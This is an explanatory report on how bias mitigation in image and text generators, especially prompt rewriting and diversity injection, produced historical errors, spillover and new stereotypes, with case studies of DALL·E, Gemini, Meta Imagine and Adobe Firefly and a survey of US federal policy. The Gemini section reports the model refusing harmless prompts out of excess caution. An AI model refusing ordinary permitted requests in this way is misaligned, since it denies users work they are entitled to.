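# When bias mitigation in generative models produces new stereotypes

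## What bias mitigation does and how it can create a stereotype

Bias mitigation in generative AI is any change to a model's data, training, prompts or outputs that aims to reduce skewed or stereotyped portrayals of people. Developers use it because image and text generators tend to produce the same kind of person when a request doesn't describe the person. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys research from 2022 to 2025 on this tendency and on attempts to correct it. It cites user studies in which skewed images of a group changed viewers' beliefs about the group's real make-up.

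Many bias mitigations make a model's output more varied, but some also introduce new distortions, such as showing a person of the wrong race in a historical scene or replacing an insulting cliché with a flattering one. Judging these cases requires knowing how a model turns a request into an output, where developers intervene, and what would prove that the intervention caused the result.

### From "a firefighter" to a picture or a story

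Smith and colleagues describe most text-to-image models as having three parts. When a user types "a firefighter", a text encoder trained on huge numbers of internet texts or captioned images converts the words into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, working in a compressed format, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, moving towards an image that fits the embedding. A decoder then expands the result into pixels.

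The user did not specify the firefighter's sex, age, skin colour or country. A photorealistic image cannot leave these blank, so the network fills them in with whatever accompanied "firefighter" in its training data. It may also exaggerate the pattern. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training set. Smith and colleagues suspect that compression makes this worse by discarding fine detail, such as particular skin tones, that the training data seldom contained.

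A chat model arrives at its default person differently. When asked for a story about a firefighter, it generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. A name or pronoun usually appears early in the story. If "he" has an 80% probability at that point and "she" has 20%, about four in five stories will be about a man, and everything after the pronoun depends on it. Some newer image generators work similarly. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generation, from 2025, is autoregressive, meaning it also builds its output piece by piece.

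Defaults vary with the request as well as the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the people in images from an early trial of that generator as mostly white, young and female. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that when DALL·E 3 was tested on prompts for single people, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 86% of the results were male and 90% were white. For GPT-4o image generation, the figures were 79% and 67%. The two findings on sex for DALL·E 3 need not conflict, because the trial users probably asked for different things than the testers did, and OpenAI had changed the system in between. But describing a model's default person without naming the prompts can mislead.

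### Where developers intervene

Developers can act at several points between the raw data and the finished output.

- Training data: they remove, add or reweight examples before the model learns from them. Giving each photograph of a woman firefighter double weight, for instance, has roughly the effect of showing it to the model twice.
- Prompt rewriting: software changes the user's request before the generator receives it, so that "a firefighter" might become "a Korean woman firefighter". When the rewriting adds race, gender or another identity that the user did not specify, it is diversity injection.
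- Steering during generation: a program checks the half-finished image and nudges the remaining steps towards a desired mix, or it alters the embedding to weaken the link between an occupation and a gender. Checking at every step makes generation slower.
- Post-training: after a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example answers, on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results. Image developers likewise fine-tune a finished model on more varied pictures.
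- Output filters: a classifier inspects the finished image or text and blocks what breaks the rules.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* introduced a mitigation for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter." OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but did not explain the method. A spokesperson later told the magazine New Scientist that the company modified users' prompts. OpenAI disclosed more about its method for DALL·E 3, in which the chat model GPT-4 wrote the detailed prompt. OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so that it would describe more varied people. Early versions sometimes overdid this and added people to scenes that had none.

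Every such intervention needs a target distribution, the mix of people it should produce for a given request. The target could be equal shares of men and women, or it could match the actual workforce. For a job as heavily male as firefighting, these two targets lead to very different pictures. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend the target they choose. Most also measure the distance to it without stating how close is close enough, so almost any reduction in the gap can count as success. Smith and colleagues call this "target fairness" and contrast it with "threshold fairness", which adds an explicit pass mark and an allowance for measurement error. They also warn that a model can reach a 50/50 split and still serve a group badly. This is the survey's most useful point for the study of new stereotypes, because a head count doesn't measure how the people in the picture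 appear.

The survey also found no standard benchmark for mitigations. Smith and colleagues want one that measures side effects alongside bias reduction, image quality, adherence to the prompt and performance on unfamiliar concepts. Published product tests do not meet this need. In 2025, OpenAI published figures on gender, race and skin tone for GPT-4o image generation. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* cover sexual, violent, hateful and otherwise prohibited content, with no results on who appears by default. Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode that expands a basic prompt before generating the image, which gives the system another opportunity to choose details about a person that the user left unspecified.

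### Stereotypes, tropes and representational harm

A stereotype attaches a trait, role or setting to people because of the group they belong to. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from representation bias, which concerns how often a group appears. For example, suppose one in fifty generated firefighters is a woman, and the women always smile beside the engine while the men carry hoses into the smoke. The stereotype is in how the women are shown, and it can remain even after the proportion of women is fully corrected.

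A trope is a stock portrayal of a kind of person that audiences recognise from films, advertising or news, such as the disabled person whose role is to inspire everybody else. Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed, rather than by what its members are given or denied. A picture generator that shows women firefighters only as decoration does representational harm, even if no particular woman can identify anything she lost. Hiring software that rejects women from a fire service does a different kind of harm, because it denies them jobs.

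Under these definitions, a stereotype need not be hostile. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) draws on the stereotype content model from social psychology, which sorts stereotypes by perceived warmth and competence. According to this model, observers often see people with disabilities as warm but incompetent. They may mean this kindly, but the view is associated with a supposed need for protection and with low social status.

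### Five ways a mitigation can go wrong

Ordinary users most easily notice bias mitigation when it is applied in the wrong context. A varied group is a reasonable response to the prompt "firefighters", but a request for the members of a particular historical body has a factual answer. When Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, added a diversity instruction to a prompt for the Founding Fathers of the United States, DALL·E 3 drew a racially mixed group.

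In an overshoot, the mitigation suits the request but pushes the output past its target. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open language model OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. Post-training raised the share of female workers, and in all but the most male-dominated jobs that share exceeded the one in US labour statistics. The researchers used those statistics as their benchmark, but OLMo's developers had not announced matching them as a goal, so the result is an overshoot only by the researchers' measure. The term "overcorrection" covers both overshoot and mitigation applied in the wrong context.

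Attribute entanglement occurs when changing a person's identity in a prompt also changes other parts of the image. For example, a developer who adds "Indian" to "a firefighter" gets an older uniform and a poorer street as well as a different face. The extra change can also affect someone else in the picture. In a DALL·E 3 example that OpenAI published, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist. Calling the guitarist "Asian" tended to make the violinist Asian too, but calling him "African" didn't affect her in this way.

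Mitigation can also replace a negative stereotype with a positive one. For example, developers might train a chat model not to describe Black women as angry, and the model might then describe every Black woman firefighter in its stories as resilient. Each story would be complimentary, but across a thousand stories the model would still be assigning a trait by group, and the characters would be no more individual than before. A test that measures only negative language would show an improvement because "resilient" is a positive word.

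Spillover is a change in bias on one dimension caused by mitigating bias on another. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) give the example of musicians generated by the image model Flux, where more gender diversity came with a more skewed age distribution. They also applied a published debiasing method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one bias at a time, over 26 occupations and eight dimensions that included age, clothing and disability. The targeted bias fell in most cases, but in over 29% of cases biases on other dimensions got worse. One likely mechanism is entanglement between attributes. If the women a model generates are nearly all young, adding women lowers the average age.

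What counts as "worse" in that figure depends on which mix is treated as ideal. Shukla and colleagues measure the distance between the observed mix and the ideal before and after an intervention, then subtract the second from the first, so a negative score means the mix moved further from the ideal. Their usual ideal is an even split. When they scored the same pictures against the mix in 48 real photographs of computer programmers, the score for diversifying programmers' clothing in one model fell from +0.88 to −0.79, because the ideal was now informal dress.

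Spillover appears in language models too. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four debiasing techniques on ten small open models, targeting race, religion, gender or profession and then testing all four dimensions. Their main score combines two measurements:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

LMS is the percentage of test items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an irrelevant one. SS is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the one that contradicts the stereotype, with 50 as the ideal. The combined score rose significantly on the targeted dimension in only 20.6% of cases, and it fell significantly in 31.5% of the tests on untargeted dimensions. A fall can come from lost coherence as well as from more stereotyping, so the 31.5% is not a count of new prejudices. The religion test also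 had only 78 items, so small changes could look large. Despite these limits, the experiment gives good reason to test more than the dimension a mitigation targets.

### Four grades of evidence that the mitigation was the cause

When a mitigated model produces a skewed output, the cause may be the mitigation, the training data, the prompt, or chance in a small sample. Studies in this field vary widely in how well they support causal claims, and they can be sorted into four grades.

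The strongest evidence comes from running the same model with and without the mitigation, many times on the same prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test of this kind. The company trained two copies of an earlier image generator with identical settings, one on its full dataset and one on the same data after a filter had removed violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy generated more men than women, and the second generated men almost exclusively. The filter was a safety measure unrelated to chief executives, but it had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by only 6%. Reweighting the remaining images reduced both changes to about 1%, and the model's behaviour moved back towards that of the unfiltered copy. Since only the data differed, there is little doubt that the filter caused the shift. The test doesn't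 show whether another model, or the same mitigation at another strength, would behave the same way.

The next best evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after successive stages of training. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 before post-training with three later checkpoints. The odds that the model made a worker of unspecified gender female were 2.31 times the original model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. This places the change in post-training, but each stage includes millions of examples serving many purposes, and the comparison does not show which of them mattered. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the first stage's training data, too little to explain the shift. The original model also cannot follow instructions, so the researchers had to word its prompt differently, which may account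 for some of the first increase, from 1 to 2.31.

Comparing different models gives weaker evidence. Tian and colleagues compared DALL·E 3, which has many mitigations, with Stable Diffusion XL, which has few, to study how mitigation affects images of disability. The models also differ in their training data, their design and how they process prompts, and any of these could have produced the differences that Tian and colleagues found. A comparison like theirs can therefore suggest that a mitigation is the cause but can't establish it.

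The weakest grade of evidence is inference from output alone, where an observer sees a surprising result from a finished product and infers a hidden correction. Gadhia and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which commercial language models consistently favoured women when ranking résumés, and they read this as suggesting that post-training can overcompensate. It may well have done so, but the audit had no versions of those models without post-training for comparison. A developer's admission establishes that a mitigation exists, but not that it caused a particular result. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the company modified DALL·E 2 prompts, but tying a particular odd picture to that modification would still have required running the same prompt with it switched off.

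## How prompt rewriting went wrong in deployed image generators

Prompt rewriting appeals to developers because changing a rule that edits the user's words is much quicker than retraining the image model. Between 2022 and 2024, generators from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Adobe produced people, or words about people, that users had not asked for. OpenAI confirmed that it rewrote prompts. Google confirmed that its attempt to show a range of people had caused errors, but did not describe that attempt as rewriting. Meta and Adobe confirmed neither.

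### How a rewriting rule works

Image companies rarely publish their rewriting rules, but academic researchers have described one of their own. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) presents a five-step rule that GPT-4 uses to edit users' requests for images of people at work before they reach the open image model Stable Diffusion XL.

1. Detect a person. GPT-4 answers whether the prompt includes a profession or a social media influencer, and finds the person doing the job. Asking about a "person" instead extends the rule to other requests.
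2. Check for a stated identity. GPT-4 answers whether the prompt includes a country, nationality, race or ethnicity, and whether the person is female, male or of unknown gender.
3. Draw a term. If the user gave no race, the rule picks one at random. It does the same for gender.
4. Insert the term. "A photo of a teacher" might become "a photo of an Asian male teacher".
5. Generate. Stable Diffusion XL receives only the edited prompt, so it cannot distinguish the user's words from the added ones.

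The identity check depends on words for nationality, race or ethnicity, which historical prompts often lack. "German soldiers in 1945" includes a nationality, so this rule would add no race. "Delegates to the constitutional convention of 1787" includes no country, race or ethnicity, so the rule, read literally, would add a race chosen at random, although every delegate was white.

A random draw almost never gets such a group right. Suppose a prompt asks for five people who historically shared one descent, and the rule draws one of four descents for each person with equal odds. Each person comes out right with probability 1/4, and the draws are independent, so:

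P(all five right) = (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

On average, 1.25 of the five people are depicted correctly. In about 24% of images (243 of 1,024), none are. If all five were also men and the rule randomly picks one of two sexes for each, the chance that all five are correct falls to 1 in 32,768.

Changing the odds doesn't solve the problem. If the rule draws the correct descent 60% of the time, all five people are right in only 8% of images. Getting all five right in 95% of images would require the correct descent in 99% of draws, and the rule would then hardly vary the firefighters either. A better solution is to check each prompt first and skip the draw if the group's descent is a matter of historical record. If the check catches 95% of these prompts, and the image model depicts those groups correctly without the rule, about 95% of the images are right. Requests for firefighters stay as varied as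 before, provided the check doesn't classify them as historical.

### DALL·E 2 and the words on the signs

OpenAI introduced its mitigation for DALL·E 2 in July 2022, saying it worked at the "system level" and should make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* gave "CEO" as an example of a prompt that would trigger it. According to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, that prompt produced almost exclusively white men before the update and a much more varied set afterwards.

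OpenAI reported a twelvefold rise in users who said the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but gave no starting rate. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, it was at most about 8% before the change, but it could have risen from 8% to 96% or from 1% to 12%. The question would also have counted some errors as successes, because a user who saw a racially mixed constitutional convention could truthfully say that it included people of diverse backgrounds.

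Users worked out how their prompts were being rewritten by asking for pictures of signs. One user entered the unfinished prompt "person holding a sign that says", and The Daily Beast reported that some of the resulting signs showed words for a race or gender. The simplest explanation is that software had added a term to the end of the prompt. If it added "Black woman", for instance, the generator would have received "person holding a sign that says Black woman" and painted the last two words on the sign. Other users got similar results when they asked for pixel art of a person with a text sign.

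These pictures are stronger evidence of prompt rewriting than an unexpected face would be. A varied set of teachers could come from retraining, rewriting or chance, but an identity word on a sign suggests that the word was in the text the generator received. The spokesperson later confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI modified prompts. Users could still only infer which terms were added, how likely each one was and where it appeared in the sentence.

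The added words did not change what the model had learned. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the technique was a "band-aid" because DALL·E's underlying defaults were as biased as before. She still thought it was better than nothing, since people see the output and not the defaults. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) supports both points. DALL·E's pictures of people in various occupations had a range of skin tones and masculine and feminine features, but complex biases on other dimensions persisted. The researchers took their examples from the first page of results for each prompt, which shows that the biases were easy to find but not how common they were.

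### DALL·E 3 and the chat model as editor

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, ChatGPT wrote the whole prompt, so an identity term became part of an ordinary sentence instead of a loose word at the end. ChatGPT was meant to add identity details only to prompts that left them open, which OpenAI called "ungrounded". OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately chosen to show a broad range of identities in groups whose make-up the user had not specified, and acknowledged that the mix might not match the population of any particular culture or place.

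The most obvious failures came from the first step, detecting a person. One prompt in the system card was for tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes. ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles to the scene. OpenAI called this "over-grounding".

An added term could also change parts of the image other than the person. OpenAI published two images of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park. The prompts were identical except that one called him Japanese, and the blurred scenery behind him was different in that image.

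The rewriting could also fail to apply its diversity instructions. OpenAI warned that the context of a chat could let a request bypass them, and gave the example of two people holding signs that say "we the people", who work at "The Bank of the People".

OpenAI tested several versions of the rewriting before release. The company could tune ChatGPT's instructions, have another language model rewrite the prompt a second time, or do both. The scores below combine several tests of whether the system edited prompts as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI cautioned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

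| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex. Tuning alone gained 3.2 points, compared with 16.3 for the best combination. Some of DALL·E 3's rewriting errors may therefore reflect a decision about speed more than the limits of language models in 2023.

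DALL·E 3's rewriting could remove identity as well as add it. To prevent images of public figures, ChatGPT replaced their names with descriptions. In OpenAI's examples, Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician", while LeBron James became "a professional basketball player", with no mention of race. The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* reports that when OpenAI's hosted DALL·E was asked for pictures of US politicians, it returned people with some of the named person's general characteristics, and the Obamas came out white. This was a privacy measure, not a bias mitigation, but it failed in a related way. A name implies a race without stating it, and when the rewriter drops the name, the image model uses its default.

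*DebiasPI* (2025) reports a different problem, which outside researchers found when they used their own prompts to diversify DALL·E 3's images. They gave the generator lists of races, or of races and genders, to use in pictures of people's careers. In 93 of 200 images, DALL·E 3 drew two panels showing a person before and after career success. Both panels should have shown the same person, but sometimes the race or gender changed. Skin tone differed in 14 images, and the successful person was lighter in all 14. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all 14 being towards lighter skin would be 1 in 16,384. The lists did put people of several races into the pictures, but some of those pictures associated success with lighter skin. The experiment cannot show whether the lists caused that association or revealed an existing one.

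### Gemini and Google's explanation

Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app in early February 2024. On 21 February, social media users began sharing Gemini pictures that showed the Founding Fathers as people of colour (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*), and by the next day Google had paused the feature. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* also describes images of a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier. Gemini often failed to produce images of white people when asked, which led conservative commentators to accuse Google of anti-white bias.

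In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

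These causes produce different errors. The tuning could turn an eighteenth-century delegate into a Black woman, because the system varied people's race and gender even when the historical record showed who they were. The caution could make Gemini refuse to draw "a white veterinarian with a dog", a request that Raghavan said it should have followed. Fixing the tuning would not have ended the refusals. Raghavan did not explain why the caution had increased.

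OpenAI confirmed the method it used for DALL·E 2 but did not link any particular odd picture to it. Google did link Gemini's odd pictures to its mitigation, but Raghavan called the method "tuning", which could mean further training, hidden instructions to the chat model or edits to the user's prompt. Many observers assumed that Gemini rewrote prompts, and they may have been right, but Google did not confirm it in its explanation.

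Google's later measurements suggest that the variety came from something added to Imagen 2, the image model behind Gemini's feature. Google's Imagen 3 Team (2024) reported in *Imagen 3* that when Imagen 2 was tested without the app, about two thirds of the people it generated looked masculine and 69% had one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale. These figures come from generic requests for people, not historical ones, but a model with these defaults would be unlikely to depict the Founding Fathers as Black unless something steered it that way.

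### What Google changed before restoring images of people

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff on 27 February that the company would make structural changes, update its product guidelines, improve its launch process and test more thoroughly. Michigan Public reported that he hoped to relaunch within weeks, but Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the relaunch announcement to 28 August, six months later.

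Gemini now used a new image model, Imagen 3. At first, only paying subscribers could generate images of people, and only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists unspecified "technical improvements", better evaluation sets, exercises in which testers tried to make the system fail, and clear product principles. Google continued to block photorealistic images of identifiable people and all depictions of minors, and warned that some images would still be wrong.

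The technical report on Imagen 3 is more specific about the goal. When a prompt leaves details of a person open, Google aims for variety "within the requirements of a user prompt", so the user's request comes first. The report compares the two image models on generic requests for people:

| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Images of people who looked feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Images of people with the three lightest skin tones | 69.2% | 63.6% |
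| Prompts whose images all showed one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Prompts whose images all fell in one skin-tone band | 25.9% | 19.7% |

With Imagen 3, the share of prompts that produced only one gender fell by more than two thirds, while the overall share of feminine-looking people rose by less than five points. Google wanted a mix of men and women for generic prompts such as "a doctor". But a prompt for the delegates of 1787 should produce only men, so a test that rewards mixed results would be misleading for that prompt.

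In another test, Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. The share of people with the three lightest skin tones fell from 71% with Imagen 2 to 59% with Imagen 3, while the share with the two darkest rose from 0% to only 0.3%. Most of the shift was to the seventh and eighth tones on the ten-tone scale, which rose from 5% to 13%.

Google also checked for the kind of error that had led to the pause. Its testers looked for pictures that didn't match the people requested, including cases where the prompt named a historical or cultural group whose members would be expected to have a particular identity. *Imagen 3* reports that the model behaved as users would expect, but doesn't give the number of prompts or errors. Google tested the image model on its own and noted that products using it might perform differently. This is an important limitation for Gemini, because the error had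 probably arisen in the product built around the model.

### Meta's Imagine and Adobe Firefly

Within three weeks of Gemini's pause, reporters had found similar pictures from two other companies' generators. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) tested Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages. Imagine drew Black popes, and many of its groups of Founding Fathers were racially mixed. It drew a group of Asian women for "a group of people in American colonial times" and only women for professional American football players.

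The Asian women and the female football players are odd results for a system meant to add variety, because everyone in each group has the same changed identity. A rule that chose a descent and a sex separately for each person would rarely do this. If four descents and two sexes were all equally likely, five people would match on both in only 1 of 4,096 images. A rule that added one phrase, such as "Asian women", to the whole prompt would do it routinely. Such a rule would also get a historical group entirely right more often than separate choices would, but its errors would apply to everyone in the group. The idea that these systems added a single phrase is a guess from a few pictures. In Meta's case, even the existence of a rewriting rule is an inference, because the company did not immediately respond to Axios.

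Imagine also refused prompts containing "Nazi" or "slave". It produced nothing for "pope", but it drew a group of popes when asked for one. Blocking words prevents some embarrassing images but doesn't make the generator more historically accurate.

Adobe's generator, Firefly, had been making similar errors for longer. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tried prompts like those that had caused trouble for Google. When asked for "German soldiers in 1945", Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. It also drew Black Vikings and Black men and women at the Constitutional Convention. If Firefly rewrote prompts, it either did not check for nationality or did not treat nationality as determining a person's race.

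Albergotti's request for a comic book character is better evidence of a deliberate intervention. He asked for an old white man and got pictures of a white man, a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. An image model may have little training data about the convention of 1787, but it should be able to draw a white man. Three of the four pictures showed the wrong race or sex, which suggests that something was overriding the prompt, although one set of pictures can't prove it.

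An Adobe customer had complained about the same problem the previous May. The customer wanted an elderly white man for a comic, but said that Firefly kept producing one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white character. If the system had chosen among four descents independently and with equal probability for each picture, only about 9% of four-picture sets would have contained one of each (4!/4⁴ = 24/256). If the customer saw this set repeatedly, Firefly was probably distributing the four descents across the pictures rather than choosing each at random. Such a system guarantees variety in every set, but anyone who wants four versions of the same white man will get three wrong pictures.

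Albergotti attributed the results to designers' attempts to avoid racist stereotypes. He described two common methods, adding hidden instructions that ask for a range of ethnicities and changing the user's prompt in the background, but did not establish that Adobe used either. Adobe had trained Firefly on stock, openly licensed and public-domain images, a very different collection from Google's, and Albergotti took the similar errors as a sign that the problem was not specific to one company or model. The training data could still have contributed, because a stock library with many deliberately mixed ethnic groups could lead a model to draw ethnically mixed delegates without any prompt rewriting.

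Adobe, too, pointed to its training data, saying that it used diverse datasets to avoid harmful stereotypes. It called the pictures "inadvertently off base" and said that it could fix problems by retraining or adjusting filters. It added that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events, which answers the complaint about the German soldiers but not the one about the comic book character.

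### Who appears by default in 2026

*Rendering misrepresentation*, an April 2024 Brookings Institution article by Baum and Villasenor, described two ways in which recent attempts to reduce bias in image generators had backfired. Some tools still failed to show diverse people, and others showed diversity where it did not belong. The Gemini pictures made the second failure famous, but a large test from January 2026 found the first.

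For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts asked for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone", and each model produced 400 images per prompt. Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the people from Google's model and 96.9% of those from OpenAI's as white. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

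A rule that drew one of four descents with equal odds would have produced about 400 white people in each set of 1,600. The software counted 1,535 and 1,550, so no such rule was working on these prompts. But Balestrio used the companies' developer interfaces rather than their chat apps, and OpenAI noted in 2023 that its mitigations could differ between the two. The result therefore doesn't show whether someone using Gemini or ChatGPT would have seen the same pattern. It also doesn't show that Google abandoned diversity injection because of the events of 2024.

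The racial labels are less certain than the percentages make them seem. Balestrio also measured skin colour directly and found that the people Google's model generated had darker and more varied skin than those from OpenAI's, though the software labelled nearly everyone in both groups white. Some of them might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4o image generation in 2025 was much lower, at 67% white, but it tested an earlier model with prompts that included occupations and moods.

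The default gender depended on the company. Google's model drew women in 93.7% of images, while OpenAI's drew men in 70.6%. A small change of wording could reverse the result for OpenAI's model. The prompt "a human being" produced men 99.2% of the time, and "someone" produced women 72.5% of the time. A developer who tested a mitigation with only one of these prompts could misjudge which gender the model favours.

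Rewriting has also become harder to detect from outside. DALL·E 3 received a written prompt from a separate chat model, but OpenAI built its later image generator into GPT-4o, so there may be no written prompt whose added words could appear on a sign in the picture. ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, can also search the web while it prepares a picture, so in principle it could look up who attended the constitutional convention before drawing the delegates.

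## Deciding when diversity is right and testing for factual errors

An evaluator has to decide what a picture should show before judging whether a mitigation improved it. For a picture of the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, the evaluator can check the list of who they were. No such list exists for "a CEO", so two people who want different mixes of CEOs can disagree about whether the same mitigation helped.

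### Five candidate targets

The table applies five possible targets to three prompts. An aspirational mix shows a group as someone thinks it should be, such as a profession with more women than it has now.

| Target | "a CEO" | "a 1943 German soldier" | "a family in Lagos" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Half women, with every racial group equally common | Half women, and mostly people who aren't white | Mostly families who aren't Black |
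| Real-world shares | Mostly men, with a racial mix that depends on the country | Almost always a white man | Almost always a Black Nigerian family |
| Aspirational mix | More women than among today's CEOs | No sensible meaning | Families of varied income, religion and size |
| Historical fact | No answer unless the prompt names a company and a date | Almost always a white man | No answer unless the prompt names a family or a date |
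| User's choice | Whatever the user specifies, or several options to pick from | An accurate soldier, unless the user asks for an invented one | Whatever the user specifies, including a Lebanese or Indian family |

Matching real-world shares isn't fully neutral, because the developer still has to choose a population. It could be the CEOs of large American companies or those of all the world's companies, and a user in Lagos may have neither group in mind. Matching the population can also give most users uniform results. If one CEO in ten is a woman and a generator that matches this share produces four pictures independently, about 66% of users will see four men (0.9⁴). With equal shares of men and women, about 6% will.

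Equal shares are easy to measure, and they are defensible for "a CEO" if the images are meant to show who could do the job. But they produce the kind of picture that embarrassed Google when applied to the soldier, and they would make most of the people in images of the Lagos family foreigners.

Historical fact can mean a list of people, such as the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, or a distribution across a large group, such as the millions of German soldiers in 1943. Those soldiers included a few thousand Indian volunteers, so one picture of an Indian man in German uniform is historically possible, but a generator that showed Indian men in a quarter of its pictures of German soldiers would mislead.

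The Lagos prompt shows a weakness of counting people by race. If every picture shows the same Black couple with two children in the same courtyard, the count will not reveal an error. The variety that matters here is in income, religion, dress and housing, which the usual racial categories don't record.

### The argument that intervention is distortion

The most consequential statement of this view is Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), treats "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a distortion caused by diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Its main example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

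There is a strong case for this position. Somebody who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers wants to see, or show others, what they looked like. If the developer has set the model to show something else, the user gets the developer's preference instead of the fact and may have no way of knowing. Users who know least about the period are the most likely to be misled. Even when a prompt has no factual answer, a hidden rule means that millions of people get one company's view of how society should look without asking for it.

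The order sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words.

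This allowance for disclosure is the most persuasive part of the order. DALL·E 2's users had to work out that OpenAI was editing their prompts from words that appeared on signs in the generated images. If a company published its rule for varying the people in its images and let users switch it off, it would answer much of the complaint about hidden preferences.

The order's argument is weaker when it comes to uncorrected models. It works best if a model without intervention is accurate, but models can exaggerate the patterns in their data, as with the generator that showed a smaller share of women among engineers than its training images did. Restoring that share would make the output more faithful to the data, so anyone who cares only about accuracy should want the correction.

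The order also attributes the historical pictures to the developer's choice to train the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy. The examples suggest the model was Gemini, but Raghavan described Gemini's tuning as failing to allow for cases with only one right answer, which is an oversight. The distinction matters for testing because a developer can fix an oversight without giving up variety for other prompts.

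### What the federal rules require now

The order covers federal purchasing, not products sold to the public. It also defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so its two principles do not directly cover image generators. Its best-known example, however, came from image generators.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They must ask vendors for at least:

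- an acceptable use policy;
- a document describing the model, system or data;
- guidance for users;
- a channel for feedback.

Agencies may also request system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. They should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to demand for tools that generate images or voices. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

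Neither the order nor this guidance specifies what mix of people a picture of a CEO should show, or requires vendors to compare outputs with a mitigation on and off. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, spent 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March draft named DEI as an example of prohibited dogma and called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft removed the reference to DEI but required contractors to ensure compliance.

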